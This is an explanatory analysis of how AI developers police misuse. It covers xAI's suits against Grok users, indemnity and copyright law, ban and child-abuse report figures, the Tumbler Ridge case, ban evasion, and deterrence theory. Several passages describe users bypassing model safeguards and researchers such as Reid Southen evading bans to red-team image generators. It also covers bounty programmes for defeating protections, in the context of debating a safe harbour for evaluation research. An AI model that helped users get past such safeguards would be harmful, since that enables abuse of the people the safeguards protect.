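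An injunction doesn't require xAI to quantify its loss, but a judge has to find that money would not be an adequate remedy and that the company faces future harm. Harwood's alleged use of false names supports a finding of future harm, though his arrest may weaken it if he can't return. Federal courts only decide live disputes, so a judge may think it too early to declare that he must indemnify xAI against claims that no victim has brought.

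### What an indemnification clause can cover

The indemnification clause that xAI is using against Harwood lists claims over privacy, the right to control the use of one's likeness, and harm from content a user generates or distributes. A lawsuit by someone in his pictures would fit that description.

Texas courts don't always apply an indemnity clause as broadly as a company wrote it. In Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that a contract makes one party pay for another's negligence only if it says so specifically. Broad words such as "any and all claims" aren't enough. The court later extended the rule to strict liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. It also required these clauses to be conspicuous, for instance in capitals or contrasting type, unless the person signing actually knew about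 them.

xAI's complaint calls its clause "clear and conspicuous", which addresses only part of that test. The passage it quotes never mentions the company's own negligence. Yet people who sue xAI over Grok's images usually blame the company itself, for releasing the feature or failing to control it. If the Texas rule applies, the clause would not cover the negligence and product-defect claims, which are likely to be among the most expensive. It would not cover the cost of defending them either. In Fisk Electric v. Constructors & Associates (1994), the same court refused to make a subcontractor pay for the defence of a negligence claim under a clause without the express wording, even though the company seeking the money was found not to have been negligent.

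xAI could rewrite the clause to mention its own negligence, but the new wording would have to be in force when the user accepted it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has recorded another version of xAI's clause that opens "To the fullest extent permitted by law". Those words invite a judge to enforce as much of the clause as possible, but they wouldn't satisfy the Texas rule on their own. ConductAtlas adds that European Union law may void consumer terms that create a significant imbalance between the two sides. American judges can refuse to enforce a term they find unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided. The part of xAI's clause that covers any use of Grok, even by someone who followed the rules, looks particularly exposed to that objection.

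### When copyright law overrides a contract

Henderson and Lemley question AI companies' terms more generally, arguing that developers are trying to control things they probably don't own. Current US law gives no copyright in material without a human author, and most developers disclaim ownership of what their models produce. An automated training process produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects those either.

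A developer might use a contract to get control that copyright doesn't give it. But federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and American courts disagree about when contract claims fall into that category. Many follow ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), which treats a contract claim as different because the user agreed to the terms. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view when Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court rejected its claim as an attempt to control copying. In 2024 Judge William Alsup in California rejected X's contract claims against Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts, because X was building "its own private copyright system".

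Terms that forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model are most at risk on this argument. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses stand a better chance, especially if they are specific and have little to do with copying. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once had a term that came closer to copyright. It warned users who infringed somebody's intellectual property that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Henderson and Lemley thought a suit on such a term might well be preempted.

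The copyright objection has little force against Harwood or Bloodworth. A promise not to sexualise children protects children rather than anyone's control over copying, and even Alsup accepted that copyright law leaves room for privacy laws. The federal appeals court covering Texas is also among those that generally let contract claims proceed, according to a survey by the law professor Guy Rub that Henderson and Lemley cite. The separate problems of notice, loss and money remain.

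Terms of service add little when the conduct is already a crime. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit, and note that many of the worst are already illegal. Terms of service matter more for uses that the law permits but the developer forbids. For example, the First Amendment prevents American governments from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a private company can make its customers promise not to produce them. Enforcement is most uncertain for these uses, and the risk of a company banning something useful is greatest. Henderson and Lemley point to terms that forbid people from bypassing a model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers testing whether those measures work.

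A 2025 article reported no known case of a model developer going to court over its terms of service for money or an injunction. It suggested that developers might be reluctant to sue. Companies that trained their models on other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, have reason to worry about a ruling that makes terms of service easier to enforce.

### Stolen access and ordinary accounts

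Microsoft avoided many of these problems in its suit against the Storm-2139 group by relying mainly on laws against computer intrusion. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who enter a computer system without authorisation or who "exceed authorized access" to it. Some courts once read the second phrase to include anyone who broke a website's rules. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in Van Buren v. United States (2021), holding that a person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of the system that is closed to them, not by misusing a part they may enter.

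The Act fits the allegations against Storm-2139 well, because someone who uses a stolen API key has no permission to access the system, but it fits Harwood badly, because xAI had given him access. Some scholars have argued that tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards could count as breaking into a closed area. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, since the user has only asked questions and the model has answered them. Microsoft also cited a separate law against bypassing technical protections, but the US Copyright Office similarly concluded in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails isn't the kind of circumvention that law forbids.

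The law is less clear about a banned user who returns under a false name. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. By that reasoning, a visit after a clear ban notice could count as unauthorised access. A developer would still need to prove a loss, usually at least $5,000 within a year, and the Supreme Court suggested in Van Buren that "loss" means technological harm such as corrupted files. The cost of tracing an intruder may count, but damage to a company's reputation probably doesn't.

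### Open-weight licences

Some developers, including Meta and Stability AI, publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run on their own computers. They attach licences that forbid harmful uses. Stability's licence for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, bans using the model to harass people or exploit vulnerable groups.

Licence restrictions on downloadable models are harder to enforce than a chatbot's terms. Anyone who downloads a model from Meta's or Stability's official page has to accept the licence, and so may have a contract with the developer. But people regularly repost models with the licence altered or missing, and a contract doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley found a Stable Diffusion model on a third-party platform with no terms on the page, even though Stability ran the interface.

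Open-source software licences get around this problem through copyright. The licence permits copying only on certain conditions, so a person who copies the program and ignores them infringes copyright even if they never signed anything. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people don't need copyright permission to copy them, and a licence can't use copyright to enforce its conditions. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily replace it with another program.

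Computer-misuse law doesn't help developers much. A user who removes the safety filter from a model on their own computer hasn't broken into anything. Without logs, the developer may also never learn who made an image.

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued people for using Stable Diffusion to make non-consensual intimate images, although the model's licences would almost universally prohibit that use. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued over websites that had adapted open models to make such images. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which applies whether or not the operators ever accepted a licence.

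## What the records of bans and reports show

Developers ban users and report them to the authorities far more often than they sue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts the company's reports to NCMEC over the same six months but gives no total for bans. Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* covers 2025. xAI's complaint against Harwood includes figures for 2026 up to mid-July, which Maruf quotes.

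| Company | Period | Accounts | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 11.4 million banned | 15,079 |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | No total given | 126,597 |
| xAI | January to mid-July 2026 | 52,222 suspended | 73,604 |
| Microsoft | 2025 | 22,651 suspended, blocked or restricted | 111,931 |

The figures in the table aren't comparable enough to rank the companies. Microsoft's row covers child abuse material on services such as OneDrive, Outlook, Xbox and Bing, and the company doesn't separate out cases involving its AI tools. Anthropic counts bans for any reason. In the quoted passage, xAI didn't break down its suspensions by type of violation.

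### Why ban totals rise and fall

Anthropic can ban someone who has done nothing harmful. Its help page *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason for a ban, along with repeated violations of the usage policy. When describing its bans in August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only the usage policy, but by January 2026 it had added its consumer terms, its commercial terms and its rules on supported regions.

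Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, almost eight times as many as in the first half. The increase may reflect more misuse, but it could also reflect more customers, better detection, more accounts created in bulk, or stricter enforcement against people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its products.

Child abuse probably explains very few of the bans, since Anthropic sent NCMEC only about one report for every 750 bans. Most of those reports (12,614 of 15,079) came from hash matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Such a match usually means that a user uploaded an image that was already circulating, so it isn't evidence that the user made a new one with AI.

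The older totals give reason not to treat bans as a measure of deterrence. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 in the following six months. If fewer bans meant more deterrence, this drop and the later rise would imply that users became more afraid of Anthropic in early 2025 and then lost that fear. The rate of prohibited requests per active user would be a better measure, but none of the four companies includes it in these reports.

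OpenAI describes individual cases of misuse in its threat reports. In the February 2026 report, it said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Some of the people behind the accounts had posed as law firms or US officials. Google's threat-intelligence reports also describe misuse of its Gemini models case by case.

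These reports show better than the totals what a ban takes away, which sometimes isn't much. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also wanted it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. An organisation already writing such reports can continue those operations without a chatbot. OpenAI also said that several of the accounts it banned had used ChatGPT alongside other tools, which a ban wouldn't take away.

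### From reports to arrests

A report to NCMEC is closer to a legal sanction than a ban is, because it can lead to an arrest. But reports can outnumber the people reported. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports. xAI sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and when it later resubmitted its past reports with better information, they concerned 28,255 users, or roughly five reports per user.

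A developer may also ban someone without reporting them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says the company bans users who try to get ChatGPT to write sexual stories about minors, and reports them to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved.

xAI's totals for 2026 conflict with each other. On April 22, Fernández told Senator Grassley that the company had "already submitted over 127,000" reports that year. In July the company told the court in Texas that the number for 2026 was 73,604, although three more months had passed. The April figure may include the old reports that xAI resubmitted in January, or the complaint may count only some kinds of report. xAI has not publicly explained the difference, so both numbers are best treated as rough.

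The company also told the court that its reports had resulted in at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, using the company's lower count. The number of arrests could be higher, since police don't always tell a company what became of its tip, and investigations that began in 2026 may lead to arrests later. Some of the 244 arrests may have resulted from reports made in 2025.

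According to Ars Technica, the head of safety at the social network X said that 309 of its reports to NCMEC in 2024 had led to arrests, with convictions in 10 cases. Trials take time, so the number of convictions has probably grown since. Both numbers are still small compared with the more than 4.5 million accounts that X suspended in a single year under its policy on child sexual abuse material.

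The reports may still have been very valuable, because each arrest may have stopped someone who was abusing children, whether or not it deterred anyone else. But deterrence depends on how likely misusers think they are to be arrested, and a company's total number of reports is very weak evidence of that.

### Reports that police couldn't use

The plaintiffs in a class action against xAI allege that by early 2026 NCMEC had found 90% of the company's reports useless to police. When it announced the amended complaint, Lieff Cabraser (2026) said this was because xAI had "declined to include user information".

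NCMEC's account largely supports the plaintiffs. Grassley asked the organisation in March for information about companies' reporting, and published a summary of its answer in April. More than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports were "originally deemed inactionable due to limited user information", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The plaintiffs' announcement doesn't mention that xAI then resubmitted all its past reports with fuller information, including locations.

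xAI and NCMEC describe the repair differently. Fernández wrote that xAI "promptly arranged a live meeting" after hearing of the problem. In NCMEC's version, its staff met xAI at the company's headquarters and were ultimately forced to take the matter to X Corp., which stepped in before xAI resubmitted anything. NCMEC has less reason to flatter the company, and its version makes xAI look slower to act.

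Jane Doe 4's case dates from February 2026, after xAI says it had fixed its reports. The company allegedly sent only the original photograph of a child, not the roughly 7,000 images and videos that Jane Doe 4's stepfather had allegedly made from it with Grok. The missing information held up the investigation for weeks, according to the plaintiffs. NCMEC declined to comment on the case and xAI did not respond, Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports.

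By August NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies he had written to had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). xAI now includes key details about the account holder and, where relevant, information about the prompt used to make an image, and it includes a location in "the majority of reports". This is weaker than Fernández's claim in April that every report sent in 2026 already had the new information.

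The committee credits the senator's investigation for these changes. The investigation can't fully explain the changes at xAI, which says it had finished resubmitting its reports by January 10. Grassley (2026) didn't write to Musk about them until April 8. NCMEC's complaints and X Corp.'s intervention seem to have prompted the earlier changes, and neither involved a new law or a penalty.

xAI was not unusual in sending reports that police could do little with. Police closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's for lack of information, according to The Washington Times (2026). Only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr contained any location in 2025. Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, sent 2,838 reports without usable location information in any of them. As NCMEC noted in March, US law doesn't require a company to include enough information in a report for police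 to act on it.

Amazon is the extreme case. In 2025 its AI division sent more than a million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), most of them after scanning public web data it had gathered to train AI. None of the reports gave police anything to act on. Amazon staff later checked the files and found that 99.6% of the reports were false positives and only 4,376 were confirmed CSAM.

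Amazon's mistake also distorted the national figures. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports in 2025 with a "nexus" to generative AI, and about 1.1 million of them came from Amazon. Companies identified only about 7,000 reports as cases of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM. About 30,000 more described attempts to create it by uploading a file and typing a prompt. In about 145,000 cases, a user had put an existing abuse file through an AI tool without a text prompt. Roughly 133,000 reports had too little information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved. In June, Ossoff (2026), a senator from Georgia, asked NCMEC to define "generative AI nexus". The question was reasonable, because a count that includes both users making abuse images and false alarms in Amazon's training data isn't much use for judging whether misuse is growing.

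### Tumbler Ridge

In the most serious known failure of a ban, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 after the user described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, according to Mother Jones (2026), but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

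The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Van Rootselaar also had a second account, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to the Canadian government on February 26. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who tried to come back, but it missed her. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. The ban clearly didn't keep her off ChatGPT, but O'Leary doesn't say when she opened the second account or what she did with it, so it's hard to know how much the ban hindered her.

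OpenAI changed its rules on contacting the police. Reviewers can now refer a conversation even if it doesn't include the target, means and timing of the planned violence. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under these rules, O’Leary wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

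Part of the change came before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were already in use by February, the company apparently hadn't applied them to people it had banned under the old ones. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to fix this by re-examining every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

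It is unclear whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) notes that Van Rootselaar already had a history of mental health contacts with them. A tip might have added an important detail to what they knew, or it might have led only to another visit. But the police could at least have visited her or looked into whether she had weapons. OpenAI could only close her account, and doing so cut off its best source of information about what she was thinking.

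Outsiders have had trouble checking OpenAI's promises. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company agreed to give Solomon a report on its new systems for spotting repeat violators. In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February about its practices and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June when the company hadn't complied, and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Several victims and families are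 suing the company. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that the referral rules, which are now voluntary, should be legal obligations.

### How easily banned users return

None of the developers in the table publishes the share of banned users who return, which is probably the most important missing number. The best evidence on this comes from older kinds of online services.

In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), Niverthi, Verma and Kumar studied 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each consisting of a banned account and a later one opened by the same person. The new accounts often resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and their writing style. The researchers then trained simple statistical models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.97 at matching a new account to the banned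 one, but only 0.78 at predicting, at the time of a ban, who would return.

An AI developer could try the same approach with its users' prompts, and it may also have payment and device records. But the Wikipedia pairs all come from editors who were caught, so the study can't show how many banned editors returned unnoticed. A matching system is most likely to miss people who change their habits after a ban.

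Meta removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for leaving sexualised comments or asking minors for sexual images, and then another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* (2026). Not all the linked accounts were attempts to evade a ban, since many people have an account on each service. But if Meta had closed only the accounts that broke the rules, it would have left several linked accounts open for each one it closed. Discord, a chat service, told Grassley that it was improving its software for finding other accounts held by users it had banned for child exploitation.

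A new account is also cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks the price of getting a fake account past the text-message check that many online services use at sign-up. A seller with a large stock of SIM cards receives the code and passes it to the buyer. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.26 for a US number and $0.10 for a British one. It was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and identification rules are stricter.

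These prices are the cost of passing one check. A service that also recognises a user's device or payment card would be more expensive to re-enter, which is one reason the payment requirement that X put on image generation in January may have made its bans more effective. But the sellers' main customers want hundreds of accounts, while someone returning to a chatbot needs only one, and even the Japanese price is trivial for a single account.

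Research on deplatforming, the removal of people or groups from social media, is more encouraging about bans. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined what happened after Reddit closed two forums in 2015, one devoted to abusing fat people and the other to racism. Using more than 100 million posts and comments, it compared the forums' members with users of similar forums that stayed open. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who remained cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, as measured by a list of terms typical of the closed forums. The method could miss people who had switched to different insults, and it couldn't follow those who had left the site.

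*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) compared two communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of "incels", before and after each moved from Reddit to its own website. Both communities shrank and posted less overall, but the posts of the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), Ali and colleagues traced people suspended from Twitter or Reddit to Gab, a network with looser rules. The suspended users became more active and more toxic there, though they could reach fewer people. The study only included people who had joined Gab, so it can't show how many gave up after being suspended.

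Bans on AI users probably work less well than these results suggest. Much of the damage from a social media ban comes from losing an audience, which users can't quickly rebuild on a new site. Somebody making sexual images of a neighbour doesn't need an audience, only a model that will produce the images, and another company's model may do that on the first day. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, police told Jane Doe 4 that her stepfather had chosen Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. If that is right, he was comparing products before anyone tried to stop him.

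A user who has built a business on one developer's model, or who depends on a capability no rival offers, would lose much more from a ban than one who can switch to a free alternative.

### Mistaken bans and private conversations

Developers also ban people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about one in ten of those appealed. In the previous six months it had reversed about one in thirty. Its bans may have become less accurate as their number rose sharply, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit a mistake.

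The number of wrongly banned people is hard to estimate from this, but it is presumably at least about 42,000. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, it would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules, or who created accounts in bulk, have less reason to appeal. Others may not have appealed because they rarely used the account.

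Microsoft reinstated 15% of the accounts it acted on over child abuse material in 2025. The figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because a Microsoft account may contain someone's email and family photographs, and a person who loses them is much more likely to appeal. But it does suggest that mistakes are common even with an accusation this serious.

Kashmir Hill reported one such mistake in a 2022 article for *The New York Times*. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before an appointment. Google's software flagged the images, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, which he had used for his email, photographs and phone number.

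Detecting misuse also means monitoring private conversations, and Tumbler Ridge has increased the pressure on developers to do more of it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people talk about violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons as well as dangerous ones. Even a very accurate system would flag many people who pose no danger. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning an attack. If reviewers catch all 50 but wrongly flag one in every 100,000 other users, they will send the police about 5,000 false reports along with the 50 real ones. Lowering the threshold for a referral, as OpenAI has done, catches more attackers but also produces more false reports.

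Some of those reports would send police to the home of a person who was writing a novel or had confided a violent thought to get help. People who hear about such visits may stop confiding in a chatbot, in which case the reports would also deter conduct that nobody wants to prevent.

Governments also asked OpenAI for the content of users' accounts more often, making 146 requests in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI says it disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The requests cover all kinds of investigation, so the figures don't show how often police followed up on a report from OpenAI itself.

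### Researchers who break the rules on purpose

Safety researchers test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them, which can look the same as misuse in a developer's logs. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films in response to short prompts. Midjourney banned him repeatedly, according to *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He evaded the bans by opening new accounts to finish the work, and the results were clearly of public interest.

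In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments to protect researchers who do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The second was a technical safe harbour, which would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. To provide this, a developer could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or give banned researchers a proper appeal, with reasons for the decision. More than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

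Several large developers had already promised not to sue over conventional security research, such as finding a hole in a website that exposes customers' data. In the paper, Longpre and colleagues objected that these promises mostly didn't cover testing a model for harmful output, and that a researcher who wasn't sued could still be banned. They also thought that programmes giving selected researchers special access were not enough, because the company being tested chooses who takes part.

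Developers have mostly expanded programmes of that kind. In August 2024 Anthropic offered to pay selected researchers to look for ways around its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a method to defeat ChatGPT's protections on biology. Participants in OpenAI's programme had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. These programmes find weaknesses, but they don't protect someone like Southen, who was testing something the company hadn't asked anyone to look at.

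The main argument against a broader safe harbour is that people misusing AI would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues propose judging people by their conduct, including whether they reported the flaw and avoided harming anyone. Harwood would fail that test if the allegations against him are true. With CSAM, a company's promise not to sue or ban testers would give them only limited protection, because the company can't authorize a crime and US law would still require it to report any apparent CSAM it found.

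## What deterrence theory predicts

Bans and reports deal with people a developer has already caught. Deterrence has to work on everyone else, so it depends on what they expect to happen to them. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, gave economists their standard way of thinking about this. Becker assumed that people who break rules weigh costs and benefits much as they do in the rest of their lives. In the simplest version of the model, a person offends when

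b > p × f

where b is the benefit of the offence, p is the chance of punishment and f is the size of the punishment, expressed in money. Suppose a swindler expects to make $500 by sending scam emails that a chatbot wrote, and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of a $20,000 penalty. The expected cost is $200, so he sends them. He would stop if the chance rose to 1 in 20 or the penalty rose to $100,000, since either change takes the expected cost to $1,000.

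Becker's full version also allows for attitudes to risk. If Y is what the offender gains, and U is how much an outcome is worth to him, the expected value of offending is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A 1 in 100 chance of losing $10,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1,000 both cost $100 on average. A cautious person would fear the $10,000 loss more, even though it is less likely. Someone who enjoys risk would fear the $1,000 loss more, because the other gamble offers a better chance of losing nothing.

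It costs a developer far more to catch more people than to ask a court for a larger sum. If users were cautious or indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would therefore be to sue very few of them for enormous amounts. Becker noted that English-speaking countries did something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they convicted few criminals but punished them severely. But early studies of American felonies suggested that raising the chance of conviction usually reduced crime more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. In Becker's model, this means that offenders, on balance, like risk, so rare but huge penalties deter them poorly.

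Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment people believe they face, which can be very different from the real one. Becker did not assume that people know the true odds or calculate quickly.

### Certainty, speed and awareness

Later research supports the emphasis on certainty, but mostly for the first step in punishment, when police catch the offender. Prosecutors must then bring charges, a court must convict and a judge must impose a sentence. Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence* and concluded that almost all of it concerns the chance of getting caught. There is much less reason to think that making the later stages harsher prevents crime.

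Penalties in Florida become much heavier at 18, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. But Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that under California's "three strikes" law, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group. They also estimated that the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the benefit.

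A punishment does have to be unpleasant to deter people. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the threat of imminent jail made people much more likely to pay, even though the jail terms were short. An arrested suspect may also lose a job, friends or the trust of their family before any sentence. Nagin thinks these informal penalties help explain why getting caught matters so much.

By this reasoning, xAI has chosen poor targets for deterrence. Its suits against Harwood and Bloodworth made the consequences worse for men whom police had already caught, without making it more likely that xAI or the police would catch the next user. A suit against someone who had escaped criminal investigation would do more to increase the certainty of punishment.

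Nagin also argues that police deter crime mainly by being visible where someone might commit it, and much less by finding the culprit afterwards. In a Minneapolis experiment, roughly doubling patrols at high-crime locations reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. The closest equivalent in a chatbot is a refusal or warning that appears as the user types. But most of this research is about crime in public places. When the German army arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply and fraud was less affected. Misusing a chatbot at home is more like fraud, so the patrol results may not apply well to it.

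The speed of punishment probably matters too, although there is less evidence for it. Tyler (2024) ranks it below certainty and above severity. Nagin is more doubtful, since researchers have rarely measured it and its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because some people would rather get an unpleasant punishment over with. That doesn't apply to money, since a payment due in three years is easier to bear than one due tomorrow. By Engadget's dates, xAI sued Harwood seven months after his first alleged use, and any award would come later still. A user who gets the image within a minute may give little weight to a penalty so far off.

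A threat also can't deter someone who hasn't heard of it. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs says that tougher sentences do little to deter crime, partly because criminals "know little about the sanctions for specific crimes". People who misuse AI probably know even less about lawsuits by AI developers, since there have been so few.

### The expected cost of a lawsuit

xAI's figures allow a rough calculation. Three suits against 52,222 suspended accounts is one for about every 17,400. If every suit ended in a $1 million award and the user paid in full, the threat would add about $57 to the expected cost per suspended account. The 244 arrests that xAI reported in July work out at about one for every 214 suspended accounts.

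| Outcome | Chance per suspended account | Cost to the user | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million award, paid in full | 1 in 17,407 | $1,000,000 | $57 |
| $1 million award against a user with $20,000 | 1 in 17,407 | $20,000 | $1.15 |
| Arrest | 1 in 214 | $100,000 | $467 |

The amounts in the third column are assumptions. No court has ordered these users to pay xAI anything, and an arrest over child abuse images could do someone far more than $100,000 of harm through legal fees, lost work and ruined relationships. But on these figures an arrest is about 81 times as likely as a lawsuit, so a lawsuit would have to hurt a user about 81 times as much to add the same amount to the expected cost.

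The $57 estimate could be far too high or far too low. One person may hold several accounts, as Harwood allegedly did, so the chance of being sued is higher per person than per account. The average also mixes serious misuse with minor violations. If only one suspended account in a hundred involved conduct like Harwood's, and xAI sued only over such conduct, the chance for those accounts would be about 1 in 174 and the expected cost about $5,700.

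Undetected misuse, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Silverman reports that Oregon, in its complaint, put the number of monthly users of Grok's AI features at about 117 million. If 1% of them had misused Grok, there would be about 22 misusers for every suspended account, and the expected cost would fall from $57 to less than $3. Nobody outside xAI knows the true share, and xAI may not either.

These problems change the $57 but not the comparison with arrests, because both estimates use the same number of accounts. But xAI's count of arrests ends in July, four months before the count of lawsuits, so the gap has probably grown since. On the other hand, some arrests may have nothing to do with the suspended accounts. In the complaint, as KEYT quotes it, xAI describes its suspensions and reports as "resulting in (at least) 244 arrests", while Quartz (2026) says only that they contributed to the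 arrests. Police may also have arrested people whose accounts xAI never suspended.

### Users who cannot pay

The table's second row shows what Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. A person with $20,000 can't lose more than $20,000 in damages, so raising the award from $1 million to $10 million makes no difference to them. Future earnings also count if creditors can reach them, but many people would still owe far more than they could ever pay. Shavell was writing mainly about accidents, where people with few assets take too little care, but the same limit applies to deliberate misuse.

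Suing a few people for huge sums would be a cheap policy, but it doesn't work against most individuals because they can't pay such awards. xAI's indemnification clause, which Techdirt shows the company relies on heavily, doesn't help. Once an award exceeds what Harwood owns, adding the cost of his alleged victims' claims can't further deter anyone in his position. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, argued that this inability to pay is a large part of why criminal law exists, since prison deters people who have no money to lose.

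Lawsuits most threaten people who have savings, a career and a reputation to lose. Some of these people misuse AI, but they also include researchers who test safeguards without permission and novelists whose work comes close to a forbidden subject. Such researchers and novelists are also more likely to have read the terms. If a developer threatened to sue over any violation, it might deter them more than the people it most wanted to stop.

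### Preventing harm or paying for it

In a 1984 article, Shavell compared two ways to control dangerous conduct. Liability makes people pay after they cause harm, while safety regulation sets rules they must follow beforehand. He thought liability works better when the people doing something risky understand it better than a regulator would. It can also be cheaper to run, because courts get involved only when somebody has been harmed. Regulation works better when the people responsible couldn't pay for the harm, or when they would often escape a lawsuit.

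The last two considerations are very strong for individual users. Most would never be sued, and few could pay for serious harm. A user knows best what he intends to do with an image, but that is little help if he intends harm. The harm from sexual images of a real person is also hard to repair with money, particularly once other people have copied them.

Shavell's argument is weaker against suing developers, because they have money, courts can find them, and they know far more about their models than a regulator does. So a government that accepted his reasoning might rely on prevention to control users while holding developers liable for poor safeguards. It could also require some safeguards by law.

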